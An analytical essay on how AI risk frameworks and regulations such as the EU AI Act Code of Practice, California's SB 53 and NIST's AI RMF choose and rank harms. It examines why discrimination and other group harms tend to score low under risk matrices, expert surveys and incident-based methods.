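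The wording of the definition supports the drafters, because the phrase about high-impact capabilities applies to everything that follows it. In a statement accompanying the final Code, they called the phrase the core component of the definition. But the definition was the same in December 2024, when they included the phrase among their considerations and still put discrimination on the compulsory list, so the legal text alone can't explain why they changed their minds.

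Another CDT reply accepted the drafters' test and argued that discrimination passes it. CDT cited research finding that larger models can be more prejudiced against African American English, a dialect associated with descendants of enslaved people in the United States, even as they become better at understanding it. A blanket exclusion of discrimination needs something like the assumption that better models won't have this problem. The research makes that hard to assume, although findings about one dialect don't establish that bias generally grows with capability.

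According to the letter from civil society groups, the chairs also said they wanted to "make the AI Act compliance as easy as possible" by building on safety frameworks that many companies already used. The signatories objected that all but one of those frameworks made no meaningful attempt to address human rights and child sexual abuse material. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues took the downgrade as a sign that the process was giving way to corporate interests. They also report that a participant at a workshop on the Code, unnamed under the meeting's rules, spoke of reducing requirements so that Europe wouldn't miss out on AI innovation.

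Basing the Code on existing company frameworks is efficient but circular. The Code omits harms that companies have left out, and companies then write new frameworks to match it. For example, OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers only the Code's four compulsory risks. But one of those four is manipulation, which suggests that making a harm compulsory can lead a company to include it in its plans again.

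Shortening the list didn't end complaints about the burden. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, called parts of the draft too complex and warned that they would use up "finite risk management resources" without clear added value. Hugging Face had already raised the problem of limited resources in *EU AI Act*, its comments on the first draft. It warned that heavy spending on the drafters' chosen categories would probably leave too few resources for risks with more recent evidence behind them.

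### What the final Code asks of developers

The final Code gives discrimination a somewhat better position than the third draft did. The *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces online, requires a developer to first list risks that could come from its model and could be systemic. The developer must draw on a set of examples that includes non-discrimination, privacy, freedom of expression, the environment and concentration of power. It then decides which of the listed risks are systemic, based on their nature and sources, and must add the four specified risks regardless.

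So a developer has to consider discrimination but can still drop it at the next step. Following the Act's definition, the Code treats three characteristics of a systemic risk as essential: the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale. Discrimination by the shared hiring tool could well have the second and third. But the tool's developer could observe that much weaker models also rank CVs unfairly, and conclude that the risk isn't specific to high-impact capabilities and so isn't systemic. The research on dialect is evidence against that conclusion, but the developer decides how much weight to give it. The EU's AI Office, which receives a report on each model, can disagree afterwards.

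A developer that did find discrimination to be a systemic risk could go ahead with the model only if it judged the risk acceptable, with a safety margin, just as for cyberattacks or biological weapons. But the rules for setting the limit of acceptable risk are looser. For the four specified risks, the developer must define measurable levels based on the model's capabilities, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. For other risks, it may use a different kind of criterion if levels don't suit them. This makes some sense for bias, which doesn't necessarily rise in levels the way a capability does.

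*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) calls the outcome a compromise and notes that the specified risks make almost no reference to fundamental rights except under harmful manipulation. The Code's description of manipulation mentions exploitation based on protected characteristics, such as ethnicity, so a developer must assess whether its model could help someone manipulate members of an ethnic minority. But the developer may decide, after considering the question, that it need not assess whether the model ranks them below everyone else.

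### California's catastrophe threshold

California took a narrower approach from the start. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, on 29 September 2025. The law mainly requires large developers to publish information about how they govern and manage risk, and it also protects whistleblowers who report dangers (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025).

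The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) covers only harms that meet its definition of "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must arise from "a single incident" in which the model does one of three things: gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder, without meaningful human oversight; or escapes its developer's control.

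Suppose a state agency uses a frontier model to decide applications for housing benefit, and over a year the model wrongly refuses 200,000 households that should each have received $6,000. Together, the households lose $1.2 billion, which is more than the law's figure. But there are three obstacles to counting this loss under the law.

1. The law counts deaths, serious injuries and property losses. A lawyer might argue that a benefit someone was entitled to is a form of property, but nobody can be sure that a court would agree.
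2. The losses come from 200,000 decisions on different days about different families. The agency's lawyers would say that each refusal is its own incident, and the largest of them cost $6,000.
3. Refusing an application isn't on the list of things the model must have done. It gives nobody a weapon, it isn't a crime like murder, and the model is doing the job that the agency gave it.

The third obstacle is the hardest to get around. Even if a court treated the benefits as property and traced every refusal to one faulty software update, so that the whole year counted as a single incident, the case would still fail because the model did nothing on the law's list of conduct. It would fail even if more than 50 people died after losing their homes. Covering this kind of harm would require changing both the list of conduct and the rule about single incidents.

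The law also excludes some risks, including those from publicly accessible information and from lawful activity by the federal government, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). If the benefits agency were federal and acting lawfully, the exclusion for federal activity would probably apply too.

The single-incident rule is reasonable because without it, almost any product that millions of people use could pass 50 serious injuries if someone added up small contributions over enough years, and the law would no longer be limited to catastrophes. The rule also gives developers a fairly clear type of event to plan for. But it means that the dollar figure doesn't measure how much people lose in total. A $1.2 billion loss spread across the budgets of poor households doesn't count as a catastrophe, even though a cyberattack that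 destroys $1.1 billion of property does.

### Instructions to leave subjects out

The US federal government has tried to shorten an existing list. In its AI Action Plan, published on 23 July 2025, the White House told NIST to revise its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) and eliminate references to misinformation, "Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion", and climate change. NIST records the instruction in a notice above its online copy of the framework.

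The plan presented the change as a matter of free speech. It called for developers to build AI systems with freedom of expression in mind and for government policy not to interfere. This concern has some merit in the case of misinformation. When a government agency advises companies to treat false statements as a risk, somebody has to decide which statements are false, and companies may remove lawful opinions to be safe.

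But deleting the word goes further than that concern requires. If a hospital's chatbot gives patients the wrong dose, the false information has nothing to do with political opinion. NIST could have explained the difference and told organisations to leave lawful opinion alone. The free-speech argument also does little to explain the removal of climate change, since an organisation can measure its system's electricity use without restricting speech.

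The reference to diversity is different because, in at least one place, it concerns the people who do the work rather than the harms they look for. The framework asks organisations to prioritise "workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility processes" when they map, measure and manage risks. Deleting this passage would not directly remove any harm from the list, but it could affect which harms a team lists. A team whose members have never applied for housing benefit, for example, may not think of everything that can go wrong with an application. The instruction doesn't mention bias or discrimination, so NIST could follow it fully and keep its advice on managing harmful bias.

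In July 2026, a year after the instruction to make the deletions, NIST's online text still contained the passage on workforce diversity. In August 2026 the home page of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* still described the revised version as in progress. Because the framework is voluntary, organisations may go on assessing any harm they like whatever the new version contains, but they could lose official backing for doing so. For example, an employee who wants money to study misinformation can currently tell a sceptical manager that the government's framework recommends it.

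In February 2025 the British government narrowed the work of its AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models, and renamed it the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on the most serious risks, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes including fraud and child sexual abuse. It also said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

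In the announcement, the government ranked the harms as well as dividing up the work, because it contrasted bias with "the most serious risks" without explaining how it had compared them. The institute can reasonably specialise, and Britain has other bodies that deal with discrimination. But the institute has technical staff who can test advanced models before the public uses them, and equality regulators generally don't. If those staff don't look for bias, another body would need similar skills and access to look for it equally well.

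### A duty aimed at discrimination

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act also requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases that are likely to affect fundamental rights or lead to discrimination, whether or not the developers consider discrimination a severe harm. High-risk systems include software for recruitment and for deciding who receives public benefits. The article sets no minimum number of victims or amount of loss, and the harm doesn't have to happen in a single incident. A hiring tool that put a few hundred applicants at a disadvantage would be covered, although the harm would be far below the thresholds that California and OpenAI use.

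The duty falls on the company that provides the finished system. If a small firm builds a hiring tool on a large developer's model, Article 10 applies to the firm, and to the large developer only if it also provides the tool. CDT saw this as a serious weakness. The Act's general rule on risk management has a similar weakness, because it covers only risks that the system's own developer can reasonably fix. The third draft of the Code made the firm's position worse. It required model developers to document how they looked for bias in their training data, but not to share those details with the companies that build on their models.

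The small firm can still run the test with paired CVs and find that its tool scores some names higher than others. It can then adjust the scores, try further training if the developer allows it, or look for another supplier. It will have more trouble finding the source of the bias, because the developer holds the training data and the record of what was checked, and the Code allows the developer to leave discrimination for others to deal with.

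## How harms are scored and compared

Suppose the small firm finds that its hiring tool gives lower scores to applicants with certain names. The tool also sometimes crashes, and an attacker could steal the CVs. To decide what to fix first, the firm has to compare unfair scores, lost time and stolen personal data. Most organisations compare risks by giving each one a number or a colour, and the method they choose can change the order even when everyone agrees on the facts.

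### Probability times severity

The basic formula is:

expected harm = probability × severity

If a harm could come in several sizes, the analyst multiplies each size by its probability and adds up the results.

The council's screening system wrongly refuses 1,000 households a year. Suppose there is also a 1% chance each year that someone steals the files of all 50,000 applicants, an average of 500 stolen files a year. To rank the two risks, the council has to judge how bad a stolen file is compared with a wrongful refusal. The theft ranks higher only if one stolen file is more than twice as bad as one refusal.

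Expected harm also hides the difference between a 1% chance of harming 50,000 people and the certainty of harming 500. An older definition of risk preserves that difference. *The Missing Variable* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2025) traces it to Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick, who in 1981 described risk as a set of triplets, each giving what could go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. The consequences don't have to be measured in a single unit. A list like this is harder to rank than a column of totals, but it shows whether a risk is frequent and minor or rare and severe.

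Other formulas add more factors. Flehmig and colleagues discuss one from Dan Hendrycks's 2024 textbook on AI safety:

risk = sum over all hazards of (probability × severity × exposure × vulnerability)

Under this formula, wrongful refusals would count for more if many households depended on the benefit (exposure) and had no savings to fall back on (vulnerability). The extra factors let the council record these facts. But each is another estimate that could be wrong, and an analyst who already considered savings when judging severity will count them twice.

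### The risk matrix

Organisations that don't trust their probabilities enough to calculate with them often use a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other. In a five-by-five matrix, staff rate both from 1 to 5 and multiply the two ratings to get a score from 1 to 25. Many organisations then colour the cells green, yellow or red.

Suppose both scales run from 0 to 1 and each level covers a band of 0.2, so that level 1 goes up to 0.2, level 2 goes from 0.2 to 0.4, and so on. Here are two risks on that grid:

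| | Probability | Severity | Expected harm | Matrix score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk X | 0.21 | 0.41 | 0.086 | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| Risk Y | 0.19 | 0.99 | 0.188 | 1 × 5 = 5 |

X gets the higher score, although the expected harm from Y is more than twice as large.

The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox explained how this happens in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). A matrix rounds every risk to a band, so each cell covers a range of expected harms. Here, X's cell runs from 0.08 to 0.24 and Y's from 0 to 0.2. Because the ranges overlap, the scores alone can't show which risk is larger. The score of 6 has some basis, since a risk in the middle of X's cell has an expected harm of 0.15 and one in the middle of Y's has 0.09, but X is near the bottom of its cell and Y is near the top of its own.

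Rounding can also give very different risks the same score. A risk with a probability of 0.001 and a severity of 0.99 scores 5, the same as Y, which is 190 times as likely. This is a problem for AI because many of the catastrophes on developers' lists probably fall in the lowest likelihood band, where a matrix like this one would give them the same score. Cox calculated that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of risks.

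Matrices can do even worse when the likely harms are mild and the severe ones are rare, which is common. Cox gives the example of a two-by-two matrix that divides low from high at 0.5 on each scale, and a set of risks whose probability and severity always add up to 0.75. A risk with 0.375 on each scale counts as low on both and has an expected harm of 0.14. A risk with a probability of 0.05 and a severity of 0.7 has an expected harm of 0.035, a quarter as much, but it gets a higher rating because its severity is above 0.5. Whenever the matrix rates two of these risks differently, it puts them in the wrong order, so ranking them at random would be more accurate.

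An organisation can fix part of the problem by making each level represent ten times the likelihood or severity of the one below, so that a one-in-a-hundred risk and a one-in-a-million risk no longer share a band. On this scale, staff should add the level numbers rather than multiply them. For example, a risk at level 1 for likelihood and level 5 for severity has ten times the expected harm of a risk at level 2 for likelihood and level 3 for severity. Adding the levels gives scores of 6 and 5, which ranks the risks correctly, while multiplying gives 5 and 6 and reverses the ranking.

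Matrices are still defensible as rough sorting tools. On the grid with bands of 0.2, any risk in the top corner has an expected harm of at least 0.64, and any risk in the bottom corner has at most 0.04, so rounding can't reverse their order. One of Cox's minimum requirements is that every risk in the top category should be larger than every risk in the bottom one, and a carefully coloured matrix can meet it. The council's two people could also fill in a matrix in an afternoon, whereas asking them for probabilities to two decimal places might only produce precise-looking guesses.

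The council could reasonably use a matrix to set aside trivial risks and pick out a few urgent ones, but it shouldn't conclude that a risk scored 6 is worse than one scored 5. It also shouldn't spend its money in order of score because, as Cox points out, that decision depends on information the categories don't contain, such as what each remedy costs and how much harm it would prevent.

### Adding a third factor

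Engineers often add a third number when they study how products fail. In failure mode and effects analysis, a method common in car manufacturing, they list the ways a part or process could fail and score each one for severity, occurrence and detectability, usually from 1 to 10. They multiply the three scores to get a "risk priority number" of up to 1,000. A high detectability score means existing checks probably won't catch the failure. NVIDIA's framework for frontier models also uses three factors: likelihood, severity and observability.

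The third factor, detectability, can matter a lot for AI systems whose failures are easy to miss. Suppose the council gives a system crash 4 for severity and 5 for occurrence, and gives a wrongful refusal 7 and 4. The products, 20 and 28, are fairly close. Everyone notices a crash, so it gets 1 for detectability and stays at 20. Hardly anyone notices a wrongful refusal unless the family appeals, so it might get 9, which raises its score to 252. OpenAI's rule that a tracked risk must be measurable has roughly the opposite effect.

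Multiplying three scores, like multiplying two, can rank a moderate failure above a deadly one. A failure that could kill someone might score 10 for severity but only 2 for occurrence and 2 for detectability, giving a product of 40. A failure that scores 4 on every scale gets 64. American and German carmakers' associations replaced the product in their joint 2019 handbook with a table that gives severity the most weight.

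None of these factors covers how well people and technology work together. Flehmig and colleagues reviewed standards, a textbook and recent research on AI risk, and found no formula with an explicit term for this interaction. They propose multiplying the usual result by a factor of up to 2. A value below 1 means the AI system, its operators and the organisation fit together well, and one above 1 means a poor fit is increasing the risk.

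Their example is a station that fuels ships with liquid hydrogen, where an AI system warns operators if leaking gas is about to become flammable. In the standard equation, adding a monitor to catch the AI's mistakes lowers the risk because it makes missed warnings rarer. But the equation has no term for whether the operators are trained to respond. The council's formula may have a similar gap, including the system's error rate but leaving out the clerks who no longer read the files.

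Flehmig and colleagues identify a real omission, but they don't provide a way to calculate the factor. They list what should go into it, such as training, trust, transparency and safety culture, and leave the assessment dependent on context. Two analysts could assess the same benefits office and choose factors of 0.8 and 1.4, which would often change the ranking.

### The Delphi study of 24 AI risks

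The survey that Saeri and colleagues published in June 2026 compares very different AI risks on a single scale. It is a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. Experts qualified with at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions. About 45% of those who gave an employer worked at universities, and 4% at frontier AI companies.

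The experts rated the severity only of risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. Unfair discrimination had 100 raters.

For each risk, an expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. Experts did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments continue their existing practices and add no further precautions specific to AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The researchers kept the second description short to avoid steering the answers, so experts may have had quite different policies in mind.

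MIT FutureTech, the research group that led the study, defines the five levels for ten kinds of harm. For example, "substantial" means up to 99 deaths or $1 million to $100 million in financial losses. "Severe" means up to a million deaths or $100 million to $10 billion, and "catastrophic" means more than a million deaths or at least $100 billion.

To turn the points into one score, the researchers number the levels from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic) and take a weighted average. In an example from MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, the chances are 20% negligible, 30% minor, 30% substantial, 15% severe and 5% catastrophic. Multiplying each level's number by its chance gives 0.2, 0.6, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.25, which add up to a score of 2.55.

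These five risks had the highest average severity under business as usual. The brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

| Risk | Average severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
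| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | between 5% and 10% |

Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. Pragmatic mitigations lowered the average severity of every risk by about half a point or less. Five risks stayed above 10%: three of the risks in the table, plus environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%).

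The order within the top five means very little, because only 0.05 points separate first from fifth. The list also changes with the measure. Competitive dynamics, meaning races between companies or countries that push them to release unsafe systems, ties for first by average severity but drops out of the top five by chance of catastrophe with mitigations. Environmental harm isn't among the five most severe risks under business as usual, yet it ties for the highest chance of catastrophe with mitigations.

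Averaging the levels also causes a problem like the one with matrices, because it counts a step from 4 to 5 the same as a step from 1 to 2. Suppose one risk is certain to cause substantial harm, so it scores 3. Another has a 60% chance of negligible harm and a 40% chance of catastrophe, so it scores 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 5, or 2.6. If the harm is loss of life, the first risk would kill at most 99 people and the second would kill more than 400,000 on average, but the first has the higher score. Saeri and colleagues partly avoid this problem by also publishing the chance of catastrophe.

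### Where discrimination comes in the ranking

Two risks in the study cover discrimination. One is unfair discrimination and misrepresentation, and the other is unequal performance, where a system works less well for some groups. Neither is among the five most severe risks or the five that experts most often chose as a top concern. With pragmatic mitigations, the experts' average estimate of the chance of catastrophe is between 5% and 10% for each.

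Experts could still consider discrimination a serious risk. One gave it a 70% chance of substantial harm and a 30% chance of severe harm under business as usual, citing biased systems for hiring, credit, insurance, healthcare and criminal justice. Those answers average 3.3, not far below the top five, even though the expert assigned no probability to catastrophic harm.

Another expert thought it would be extremely hard to keep the damage from biased models below $20 billion a year with pragmatic measures alone. That figure falls between two categories on the scale, because "severe" ends at $10 billion and "catastrophic" starts at $100 billion. But the question covers five years, over which the damage would total $100 billion. The estimate therefore counts as catastrophic only if the expert adds up the years. California's law similarly depends on whether many small losses belong to a single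 incident.

The gap in the scale appeared when the researchers raised the catastrophic threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion. People who tested the survey had said $10 billion was too low, and some risks already cause more damage than that each year. The researchers did not add a sixth level, which kept the survey manageable but left no obvious place for a $50 billion loss, the amount the biased hiring tool would cost in five years.

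### Putting deaths, dollars and democracy on one scale

Descriptions called anchors define each level and determine how much of one harm counts as equal to a given amount of another. In the study, "clear to systemic discrimination" and election interference both count as minor harms, on the same level as a loss of between $10,000 and $1 million. "Apartheid-like conditions" count as severe, as do a privacy breach that affects just over a million people and a loss of $100 million.

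Few people would consider all of these harms equally bad, and the researchers warn that anchors on the same level may not be equivalent. Their example is permanent authoritarian rule, which is rated catastrophic alongside a million deaths but might belong closer to 100 million deaths. If so, the scale understates risks that mainly threaten democracy, such as power centralisation, compared with risks whose worst effects are financial.

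Experts in the survey also had to use the highest level that applied when a risk could cause several kinds of harm. This rule can raise the rating of discrimination risks. The hiring tool might count as minor or substantial for unequal treatment, but its cost of $10 billion a year puts it at "severe" or above for financial harm. It gets the higher rating only because somebody has estimated that cost. Under the same rule, a risk that is severe in six ways ranks no higher than a risk that is severe in one.

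Saeri and colleagues suspect that experts found it easier to imagine a security disaster reaching a catastrophic threshold than a slow social or economic change doing so, and that this may have affected the scores.

Any scale that covers this many harms will equate some of them in ways that seem strange. A council that deals with fraud before wrongful refusals has compared money with hardship, even if it never wrote the comparison down. Published anchors at least let readers object to a particular entry and work out how the ranking would change.

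### Why overreliance came both 8th and 20th

Overreliance means trusting or depending on AI too much, as the clerks do when they stop reading the files. It was the eighth most common top concern in the study but ranked only 20th by severity.

The severity and concern rankings come from different questions and different groups of experts. Only experts who said they knew about overreliance rated its severity on the scale. To measure concern, all the experts were shown all 24 risks and could choose up to three that worried them most. Their choices were widely spread, with weapons and cyberattacks first at 26.8% and power centralisation second at 23.5%.

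Saeri and colleagues suggest two explanations for the difference. Risks outside an expert's own field may be more noticeable, or experts may care about things the severity scale doesn't fully capture. The study wasn't designed to distinguish between these explanations.

The second explanation seems at least partly right for overreliance. The study's definition includes emotional dependence and weaker social ties, and none of the ten kinds of harm on the scale clearly covers loneliness or the loss of a skill. An expert who worried about these harms could choose overreliance as a top concern but would struggle to give it a high severity score. The gap may also look bigger than it is, because scores for most risks cluster around "substantial" and a small difference in the average could move a risk several places.

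### How far to trust the percentages

A 20% chance of catastrophe within five years is far higher than some other experts have estimated. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) cites expert estimates of a 0.3% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2030 and a 2% chance by 2050.

Part of the difference may come from definitions. Saeri and colleagues note that one forecasting tournament set its threshold at 800 million deaths, and that estimates from such tournaments ranged from 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. Their own threshold is one million deaths or $100 billion in losses, and a bad enough run of cybercrime could cause losses that large without killing anyone. They say their results are within a factor of ten of those on forecasting platforms, which is fairly loose agreement.

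The choice of experts probably also affected the results. The panel consisted of specialists in AI risk, not people with a record of accurate forecasts, and earlier research found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than good forecasters do. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues, and they rated the severity of risks in their own field. The panel was also 68% male, and 79% of those who gave a region were from North America or Europe. Specialists know things that general forecasters don't, so this doesn't prove that their figures are too high, but it is a good reason to rely more on the comparisons between risks than on the percentages.

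The 24 risks overlap, which makes them harder to compare. An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could belong under either dangerous capabilities or weapons. Competitive dynamics doesn't hurt anyone directly. Peter Slattery, one of the study's authors, told Burnham in *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts* that it is "an instrumental risk that creates other risks." A ranking that includes both causes and effects can count the same disaster more than once. For the same reason, the 24 percentages can't be added up to get the chance of at least one catastrophe, which the researchers didn't ask about.

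The study also didn't ask which remedies would work or what they would cost. The estimated chance of catastrophe fell most for dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics, by about 10 percentage points each. This might mean experts think these risks are easier to reduce, or only that their estimates started high and had further to fall. A regulator could use the ranking to decide which dangers to investigate first, but would need other evidence to decide which measures to pay for.

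### Ranking harms from past incidents

Another approach starts with harms that have already happened. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) uses the AIAAIC Repository, an open database of incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms and automation. People read the incident reports and label the types of harm. The method then needs only a ranking of severity levels from mildest to worst, without an estimate of how much worse each level is.

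Vei and colleagues prefer ranking harms to scoring them because precise scores are often arbitrary. They cite research showing that curators of the AI Incident Database often gave the same incident different severity ratings because information about it was incomplete. People may agree that a wrongful arrest is worse than an offensive advert, but not that it is eight times worse.

The framework then calculates a concentration index for each type of harm, adapted from the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. In *AI Harmonics*, the index measures how much a type of harm is concentrated at a few neighbouring levels of severity rather than spread along the whole scale. Political and physical harms were the most concentrated, and the researchers conclude that these need attention most urgently. They report that the ranking stayed stable when they changed the order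 of severity or added errors to the labels.

This method is useful for an organisation with incident reports but no believable probabilities, and it lets affected people contribute to the labels. However, the index measures concentration rather than the amount of harm, so ten incidents and ten thousand incidents with the same spread of severity would get about the same score, although the second group probably hurt far more people. The method also still makes some assumptions about the distance between severity levels. Vei and colleagues show that, when the data contain only an order, their index is closely equivalent to an older one that averages ranks. An average of ranks gives every step between levels the same weight, as the Delphi study's average does.

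A ranking based only on past incidents would give no weight to harms that have not happened yet, such as an engineered pandemic.

Many harms that have happened are also missing from incident databases, because someone has to notice a harm, connect it to an AI system and make it public before it can be recorded. A chatbot's insult can be in the news within hours. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which Vei and colleagues mention, the authorities wrongly treated thousands of families as frauds, and the public learned the scale of it only years after the first accusations. When a biased hiring tool marks down applicants, the harm may never appear in a database.

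## Why harms to groups tend to rank low

OpenAI doesn't track discrimination, the EU's Code lets developers conclude that discrimination isn't a systemic risk, and the experts whom Saeri and colleagues surveyed didn't rank it among their five most severe risks. A low rank is sometimes right, since a demeaning search result is a smaller harm than a pandemic. But the usual ways of measuring and recording harm also lower the scores of harms to groups for reasons unrelated to their severity.

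### Five kinds of sociotechnical harm

A sociotechnical harm arises from a system together with the people, institutions and inequalities around it. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2022) reviews 172 articles and frameworks and sorts the harms they describe into five kinds.

| Kind of harm | What happens | A case from the research |
|---|---|---|
| Representational | A system repeats or strengthens beliefs that place some social groups below others | Searches for first names associated with Black people brought up a larger share of advertisements mentioning arrest than searches for names associated with white people |
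| Allocative | A system withholds information, opportunities or resources from a group already at a disadvantage | Advertisers targeted housing ads by race, which left minority house-hunters with fewer homes to choose from |
| Quality-of-service | A system works less well for some groups | Speech recognition made about 35 errors per 100 words for Black speakers and 19 for white speakers |
| Interpersonal | A system damages relations between people, or helps one person control or harass another | A woman's former partner kept appearing where she was, and she later learned that a second person was using her car's app |
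| Social system | Many uses together damage public knowledge, culture, politics, the economy or the environment | Automated accounts silenced opponents and gave the illusion that many people agreed |

One system can cause several of these harms at once. If a speech recogniser mistranscribes an applicant's video interview, the applicant gets worse service and may also miss out on the job if the employer relies on the transcript.

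Shelby and colleagues acknowledge that their taxonomy draws mainly on academic work with a largely European and Western outlook, so it leaves out much of what community campaigners have documented. They also warn that a fixed list can stop people from imagining harms outside it. They finished collecting papers in July 2022, and the gap may be smaller in newer speech recognisers.

### How the scores come out low

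An overall error rate can hide a much higher rate in a small group. The council's screening system wrongly refuses 2% of its 50,000 applicants, which is within the council's limit of 3%. Suppose 5,000 of those applicants write in a second language, and the system wrongly refuses 400 of them (8%) and 600 of the other 45,000 (about 1.3%). The system still meets the limit, even though second-language applicants are six times as likely as the others to be wrongly refused.

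A system can improve on average while the gap between groups grows. If 12 of every 100 speakers are Black and 88 are white, the error rates in the table average about 21%. If engineers then cut the rate for white speakers to 17% but leave the rate for Black speakers at 35%, the average falls to about 19%, which the team can report as progress.

Splitting the results by group would reveal both problems, but somebody has to choose the groups and collect the data. The choice matters because some harms affect people who belong to two groups at once. For example, an image search for "unprofessional hairstyles" returned a disproportionate number of pictures of Black women. A tester who compared women with men, and then Black people with white people, could easily underestimate the harm to Black women. Using narrower groups helps, but the estimates become less reliable because each group has fewer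 people.

Many group harms are also small each time they occur. A speaker whom voice recognition often misheard told researchers, "I modify the way I talk to get a clear and concise response." If a million people each spend two extra minutes a day doing this, they lose about 12 million hours a year, but an analyst who rates each occasion separately will call the harm negligible. Whether many small losses should count as much as a few large ones is a moral question, but analysts can't consider it if their list of harms leaves out the total.

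The same people may also suffer several small harms from different organisations. A poor family might get a low credit score from one system, be charged a higher price by another and be refused benefits by a third. Each organisation records one modest harm, and none adds them up. Shelby and colleagues note that the data behind such decisions often reflect existing differences in income and education, and one loss can therefore make another more likely.

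Responsibility for a group harm is often divided among the developer, the organisation using the system and the institutions around them. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) argues that a good fairness benchmark score describes one component and can't establish that the whole system is safe. The paper draws on research into industrial disasters, which found that accidents can happen even when every component works as specified.

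The cause may even be a device that the AI developer did not make. Pulse oximeters, the clips that estimate how much oxygen is in a patient's blood, miss low oxygen three times as often in Black patients as in white patients, according to *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians. An AI model that uses these readings inherits the error. The guide also reports that AI models trained mostly on pictures of light skin are worse at diagnosing skin conditions on darker skin, as are the dermatologists who label the pictures. If a tester treats those labels as correct, the test may miss some of the model's mistakes.

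Dividing a harm among several organisations can also make it look unlikely. Kroll and colleagues observe that organisations often multiply the probabilities of separate failures and then ignore the tiny result. Suppose the council assumes a 10% chance that the system misreads a form, a 10% chance that the clerk misses the mistake and a 10% chance that an appeal fails to correct it. Multiplying these gives 0.1%. This assumes that the failures are independent, but they probably aren't for someone writing in a second language. A form that the system misreads may also confuse the clerk, and the applicant must write the appeal in that language too. If the clerk misses half the mistakes and 80% of appeals fail, the chance is 4%, forty times higher.

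Fixing one component may therefore do less good than its owner expects. A Knight First Amendment Institute paper compares the problem to the flooding after Hurricane Katrina. The failed levee drew most of the attention, and a $14.5 billion flood control system followed. But weakened public services and other crumbling infrastructure had also contributed to nearly 1,400 deaths.

Some harms have no agreed unit of measurement. An analyst trying to score the arrest advertisements could count the people who saw them, ask people what they would pay to keep such ads away from their names, or count the jobs people lost as a result. These methods would give very different answers, and counting lost jobs would leave out the insult itself. An analyst who can't defend any of the numbers may leave the entry blank, so the harm adds nothing to the total.

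Finally, organisations learn about many problems from users' complaints, but the people harmed often aren't users. An employer who looks up a candidate may see an advertisement suggesting that the candidate has been arrested, which the candidate never sees. Even users may have no way to complain. One woman who had miscarried kept getting advertisements for maternity clothes and found no way in the app to stop them.

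Professionals who use a system every day can miss its failures too, because they see one case at a time. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a model for predicting sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) that hundreds of US hospitals used before anyone evaluated it independently. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. If clinicians didn't recognise a failure this large, they would be unlikely to notice one that affected only a tenth of their patients.

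### The health-care algorithm

The best-known example of a hidden group harm comes from American hospitals. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial algorithm that helps choose patients for programmes that give people with complex illnesses extra appointments and more attention from nurses. The paper, reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's university course reader *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, cites industry estimates that such tools cover about 200 million people in the United States each year.

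The researchers examined records from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one academic hospital. Unlike most outside researchers, they could see the algorithm's inputs, scores and the outcome it was built to predict. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of risk for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

| Comparison at the same risk score | Black patients | White patients |
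|---|---|---|
| Average cost the next year, median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Average cost the next year, top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic conditions, 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

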